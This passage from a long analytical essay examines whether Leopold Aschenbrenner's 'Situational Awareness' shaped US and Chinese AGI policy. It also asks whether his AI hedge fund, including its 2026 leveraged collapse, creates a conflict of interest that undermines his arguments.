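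The case for the recommendation was also weak. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The Commission's chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its spending on chips, neither of which is a plan to build AGI. A journalist who went through the full report found AGI mentioned only in the parts that recommended racing to it. The chapter also refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. A recommendation with so little evidence about China's aims fits the critics' worry about a race narrative, whoever the commissioners got the idea from.

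Aschenbrenner's recommendation had not led to an AGI programme by May 2026, when Dubach found that Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected. The closest thing to such a programme was the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and directed the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on using AI for science. In Dubach's view, the rhetoric Aschenbrenner had predicted arrived, but the institution did not. Dubach doesn't claim that the essay caused the Genesis Mission, and this evidence shows only that the mission came after the essay.

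### What had already begun

Much of the rivalry is older than the essay. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo beat the country's best Go player. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In May 2024, the month before Aschenbrenner published, a Chinese state-backed fund raised $47.5 billion for the chip industry. American companies' plans for enormous data centres also came before the essay. Press reports in March 2024 described a $100 billion project by Microsoft and OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner cited them as evidence for his forecast.

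The Commission had also held a hearing on technological competition with China in February 2024. Helberg helped lead it, and the commissioners later used it as a source for their chapter on technology. So they would probably have recommended something ambitious on AI anyway, but the hearing doesn't settle whether they would have chosen a Manhattan Project for AGI.

When the Commission's report came out, some people concerned with AI safety blamed their own community for helping Aschenbrenner develop his ideas. Others thought export controls on chips, which many AI policy experts had supported, had done more to start an arms race. Those controls affect China directly, whether or not Chinese officials read essays like Aschenbrenner's.

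### The Project and what happened instead

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner described a single merged effort with the American government "at the helm". In 2026 several private companies still competed to build the most capable models. The government bought from them, including through a $200 million Defense Department contract with Anthropic. In its March 2026 framework, the White House told Congress not to create a new regulator for AI.

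On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to voluntarily let federal agencies review their most powerful models 30 days before release. Ferguson says Trump had postponed an earlier version because he thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. So the race narrative did affect the debate in Washington, but in this case as a reason for the government to do less.

The government also still decided which advanced chips companies could sell to China. But reviewing models and licensing chip exports is a much smaller role than running the research or moving it to a secure site.

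Aschenbrenner's forecast might have made the Project less likely. Leicht points out that a company has less reason to build AGI if it expects spies to attack it and the government to take over the result. Companies that believed the forecast might keep their progress just below the level that would alarm officials, hide what their models could do, skip a generation so that the next jump came without warning, or lobby against intervention. Leicht warns that such tactics would undermine safety methods that rely on gradual progress.

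Leicht also thinks the Project needs unlikely timing. The government must take notice late enough that AGI is obviously close, but early enough to organise an enormous programme before superintelligence arrives. On Aschenbrenner's fast timeline, the government could have very little time to do this.

So far the evidence for Leicht's argument is mixed. Anthropic announced the abilities of Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, rather than hiding them, and gave more than 50 large organisations access. Companies and investors have lobbied. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million and argued that AI rules would help China win. But businesses often oppose regulation, so showing that these ones were trying to avoid nationalisation would take evidence of their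 private reasoning.

### What would show that the essay mattered?

The most direct evidence would be testimony from officials that the essay changed what they recommended, ideally supported by records from the time. An early draft of the Commission's recommendation that cited Aschenbrenner or borrowed his argument for a healthy lead would be much stronger evidence than the shared comparison with the Manhattan Project, which many people were already making. It would also help to know when Kuiken first raised the idea. If he did so before June 2024, the essay can't have been its source, although it might still have helped him persuade the others.

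Evidence that the essay influenced Washington would establish only half of the critics' charge, because they also fear that China will respond. The best evidence of a Chinese response would be government or Party documents that discuss the essay, or that justify a new AGI programme by pointing to American plans. The state-run China Daily (2024) reported the Commission's proposal within ten days, which shows that Chinese media notice official American proposals. Experts in the article thought the Commission's report made Washington look weak and defensive. To trace a Chinese decision back to Aschenbrenner, a historian would need to show both that he influenced the American proposal and that the proposal influenced Beijing.

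## Does Aschenbrenner's fund undermine the essay?

Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the AI boom he predicted, and he said so the day he published the essay. This is a good reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Critics make three separate objections, some stronger than others: that he profits when people believe his forecast, that he would profit from the spending a race would bring, and that his fund helps pay for the race.

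### What Aschenbrenner disclosed

The interview with Patel came out on 4 June 2024, the same day as the essay. In it, Patel named the investors backing Aschenbrenner's new firm: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; and the investor Daniel Gross. This comes more than four hours into the interview, so many readers of the essay probably never heard it. But the news spread quickly. Axios mentioned the firm on 23 June, and on 2 August Kannegieter told Lawfare's readers that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for it. For a talk he gave that September, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) printed a biography that opened with the firm.

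Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wanted to make money. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said, and he expected capital to matter a great deal in the decade after superintelligence. He also wanted independence, because he thought most people who saw AGI coming worked for AI companies and couldn't speak freely. His own firm would be a "brain trust" that let him speak in public and advise important people. Critics therefore can't fairly say he hid the fund. But by his own account he meant it to give him influence as well as profits, so his investments and policy advice were connected from the start.

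Outsiders also couldn't see most of what the fund owned. American funds of this size must report many of their US-listed holdings every quarter, but not short positions (bets that a price will fall), foreign shares or stakes in private companies. The fund's report for 30 September 2026 showed holdings of $1.58 billion, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026). Two months later the fund managed more than $10 billion, according to *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026).

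### From $225 million to $45 billion

Sources give different dates for the fund's launch. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) dates it to July 2024, when Aschenbrenner reportedly raised $225 million from the Collisons, Friedman and Gross. The fund's website gives September 2024. *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), an article republished by the Chinese site 虎嗅网, says November, but it also wrongly says that Aschenbrenner studied at Oxford. The dates probably refer to different stages, since he announced the firm in June and was still raising money in August.

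The fund invested mainly in companies that supply the AI industry. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and SanDisk, and Bloom Energy, which supplies power. The fund also bought a stake in Anthropic in early 2025. Son reports that the fund reached $45 billion in early July 2026.

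Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed heavily to buy shares. When AI shares fell that month, its lenders demanded more cash, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel, the investment firm founded by Ken Griffin. In *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.*, a New Yorker profile, Witt (2026) calls this the largest loss in hedge-fund history. Lutz, who summarises the profile, reports that the fund sold at a 10% discount, told investors it had lost about $30 billion in July, and kept its Anthropic stake.

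The $45 billion was probably the fund's own capital, with the borrowing on top. Aschenbrenner later put the July loss at 67%, and a $30 billion loss is 67% of about $45 billion. Future Nexus' *The Situational Awareness $45B Fallout* (2026) instead treats the $45 billion as the value of everything the fund had bought, including with borrowed money, and puts this at about four times the fund's own capital. But the capital would then have been only about $11 billion, and the fund couldn't have lost $30 billion and had $10 billion left. Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) gives a loss of about $35 billion, which matches Son's report that the fund fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion.

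### Profiting from belief

Kannegieter wrote that "financial incentives to increase AI hype" were a reason to examine the essay closely. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disliked his raising money from AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified".

The essay could make Aschenbrenner money by attracting investors to his fund, and by persuading other people to buy the shares the fund owned, which would raise their price. His remark about AGI being "priced in" describes the second way. The fund can profit even if AGI never arrives, by selling once enough other investors expect it.

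New investors do seem to have brought in a lot of money. Fortune put the fund at just over $1.5 billion in October 2025. At the returns Varun reports, 56% in the last quarter of 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026, that would have grown to less than $13 billion. If the figures are comparable, most of the $45 billion came from money that investors added after October 2025 and the gains on it. Aschenbrenner's record, as well as the essay, probably attracted them.

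Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors, dated 24 November 2026, shows the conflict of interest more clearly than the essay does. In it he predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), reports that he expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Other professional investors mostly expected Anthropic to reach between $120 billion and $200 billion.

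Anthropic was the fund's largest private investment and had risen about 14.8-fold. Anthropic went public the same month, so anyone who believed the letter had a reason to buy shares in a company the fund had already invested in. However, Aschenbrenner wrote the letter for his existing investors, and it became public when a stock analyst posted it online. He also admitted that he had assumed the curve behind his forecast for Claude rather than fitted it to data. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as an example of how far apart Silicon Valley and Wall Street have moved.

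A financial interest doesn't refute an argument. Readers can check Aschenbrenner's estimates of computing power against public information, whatever he owns. Kannegieter accepts this in practice, because he brings up Aschenbrenner's financial incentive and then spends most of the article on the essay's technical assumptions. Kannegieter's claim that language models couldn't reason has proved less accurate than Aschenbrenner's forecasts of what models would be able to do, even though Aschenbrenner was the one raising money for an AGI fund.

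Aschenbrenner's financial interest matters more where readers have to take his word. Outsiders can't easily check what he says about AI companies' secret algorithms, or his claim that only a few hundred people understand what is coming. On these points, it makes sense to look for a second opinion from someone who knows the companies but has no money at stake.

### Profiting from a race

In mid-2024 chanamessinger, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the fund gave Aschenbrenner and his investors a reason to want faster progress towards AGI, even if safety suffered. Investors such as Patrick Collison seemed to care more about economic and technological growth than about the dangers of AI. The contributor also objected that the fund would presumably try to profit from helping the United States stay ahead of China, which could make a race more likely while cooperation was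 still possible.

The same post gave reasons to welcome the fund. Its profits could pay for work on AI safety, which depended on too few donors, and Aschenbrenner's contacts in the industry could improve his advice. The contributor also thought the essay's influence on governments would probably matter more than anything the fund did.

The charge fits the fund's investments well. Much of the money that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend on AGI would have gone to chips, memory and electricity, which are sold by the companies his fund invests in. The policy he recommended would probably have made those companies richer.

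One reply is that the Project could have hurt investors, because officials might have limited profits or taken over a company before its shareholders gained much. Aschenbrenner had thought about this as an investor. When he listed for Patel the events the fund would have to time correctly, he said, "You got to get it right on nationalization."

The reply works better for some investments than for others. Nationalisation would threaten the owners of an AI company such as Anthropic, but a supplier of memory or power would still have a customer, and that customer would have more money to spend. The fund bought its Anthropic stake after Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, so the risk to that stake is weak evidence of his motives in 2024. His remark to Patel also suggests that he hoped to profit by predicting the government's actions, not that he expected to lose from them.

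Some of his other advice, such as slowing research for security and safety, would have cost shareholders money. Someone who cared only about AI share prices would probably have left that advice out. But most of these costs would come late, after years of spending on data centres, and by then the fund could have sold its shares.

### Paying for the build-out

Speaking to Fortune, a former effective altruism strategist raised a different objection. Effective altruists often approve of making money to give it away, but the strategist said that "at the level of Leopold's fund, you're meaningfully providing capital". On this view, the fund would do harm by speeding up AI even if Aschenbrenner had never written the essay.

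How much a fund speeds up AI depends on what it buys. When it buys shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller, not the company. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money by issuing new shares. If the fund buys new shares directly from a private company, the company can spend the money on chips or staff. According to one of Son's sources, about two-thirds of the fund's holdings just before the crash were in listed shares, including short positions, and the rest was in private companies, mostly Anthropic.

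The fund also had only $1.5 billion when the strategist spoke, far less than the $100 billion that Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly planned to spend on one project. The objection became stronger as the fund grew.

The fund may have had more effect through the people who copied it. Son reports that Aschenbrenner's followers searched its quarterly reports for promising AI shares, and *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* (Pucker, 2026) describes investors around the world doing the same. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." According to Advisorpedia's *What a $13.7 Billion Hedge Fund Sees in the Future of AGI*, the executive chairman of HIVE Digital Technologies publicly thanked Aschenbrenner's fund for buying nearly 3.4 million of the company's shares.

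These examples show that people in finance paid attention to Aschenbrenner, but not how many shares his followers bought or whether any company built an extra data centre as a result.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that the fund was a "theory of change". He thought Aschenbrenner was earning credibility in finance by betting his own money on his beliefs. A spokesperson for the fund said that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in it, which is good evidence that he really expected AI to advance quickly.

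But he had less to lose than this suggests. He told Patel that a friend had jokingly called the firm a perfect hedge. If AGI arrived, Aschenbrenner's skills would lose their value but he would be rich, and if it didn't, he would lose money but still be clever and in his twenties. The bet is also weak evidence of his views on China, because an investor can expect an AI boom without expecting a race between governments.

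Better evidence that Aschenbrenner's fear of China was sincere comes from before the fund. While at OpenAI, he warned the board in a memo that the company's security couldn't keep out foreign spies, and Son reports that he named China. He believes the memo got him fired, which OpenAI denies. According to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also gave up OpenAI shares when he refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

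Money can bias even a sincere person. Once Aschenbrenner had a fund, he had a reason to notice evidence for rapid progress and to sound confident about it. Another former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that Aschenbrenner either no longer thought AI's danger to humanity was a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous".

In *jeffreycaruso's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, jeffreycaruso (2024) asked what had happened to Aschenbrenner's concerns about safety. A commenter replied that Aschenbrenner thought making AI safe was about as hard as making it more capable, or slightly harder, so he saw no great conflict between the two. The commenter added that this optimism helped persuade investors to give him money.

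If that is right, money could distort the debate without anyone lying. Investors prefer to back people who expect AI to make large profits, and their money makes those people more prominent. An equally sincere person who wanted to slow AI down would find it much harder to start a hedge fund.

### Did the crash prove him wrong?

The crash mostly shows how dangerous it is to invest with borrowed money. If a fund owns $4 of shares for every $1 of its own capital, a 17% fall in those shares costs it 68 cents of each dollar of capital, while a fund that hadn't borrowed would lose 17 cents. Son cites reports that Aschenbrenner's fund borrowed up to this much, although its short positions and private stakes make the actual calculation more complicated.

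The shares the fund sold to Citadel reportedly rose 15% to 29% about a day later, after the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blamed how Aschenbrenner's conviction had affected the size of his positions, not the bet on AI itself. Stanciuc also thinks the fund failed at managing risk and that Aschenbrenner may well be right about AI.

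The fund's returns don't settle the matter either. Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*, reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. These figures imply a gain of about 439% in the first half, since 1.885 / 0.35 is about 5.39. An investor who put in $100 at the start of January would have had $188.50 at the end of September, while one who put in $100 at the end of June would have had $35.

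Neither the gain nor the loss tests Aschenbrenner's claim about China. The fund's investments did well when companies bought more chips and electricity, and American companies would do that even if they were competing only with each other. Witt credits him with foreseeing the enormous spending on AI infrastructure and the trouble it would cause for software companies, but notes that the American economy was growing by about 3% a year, not the 10% or more he had predicted.

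The crash does reflect on his judgement. In 2024 he told Patel that "not blowing up is task number one and two" and that the fund would have to survive a few wrong calls. Two years later it nearly collapsed in a month. He told Witt that the firm had had an "arrogant West Coast attitude" towards people in New York, and that "the market humbled us". In the essay he is similarly sure that a small group in San Francisco sees further than everyone else. Readers might reasonably trust that confidence a little less now, particularly where he asks governments to act on the one scenario he considers most likely.

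After the crash the fund stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and began looking for an experienced chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner told investors he might borrow again at lower levels, and in November the trade publication Hedgeweek reported he was exploring a relaunch. He still had a large financial interest in AI when he predicted superintelligence for 2028.
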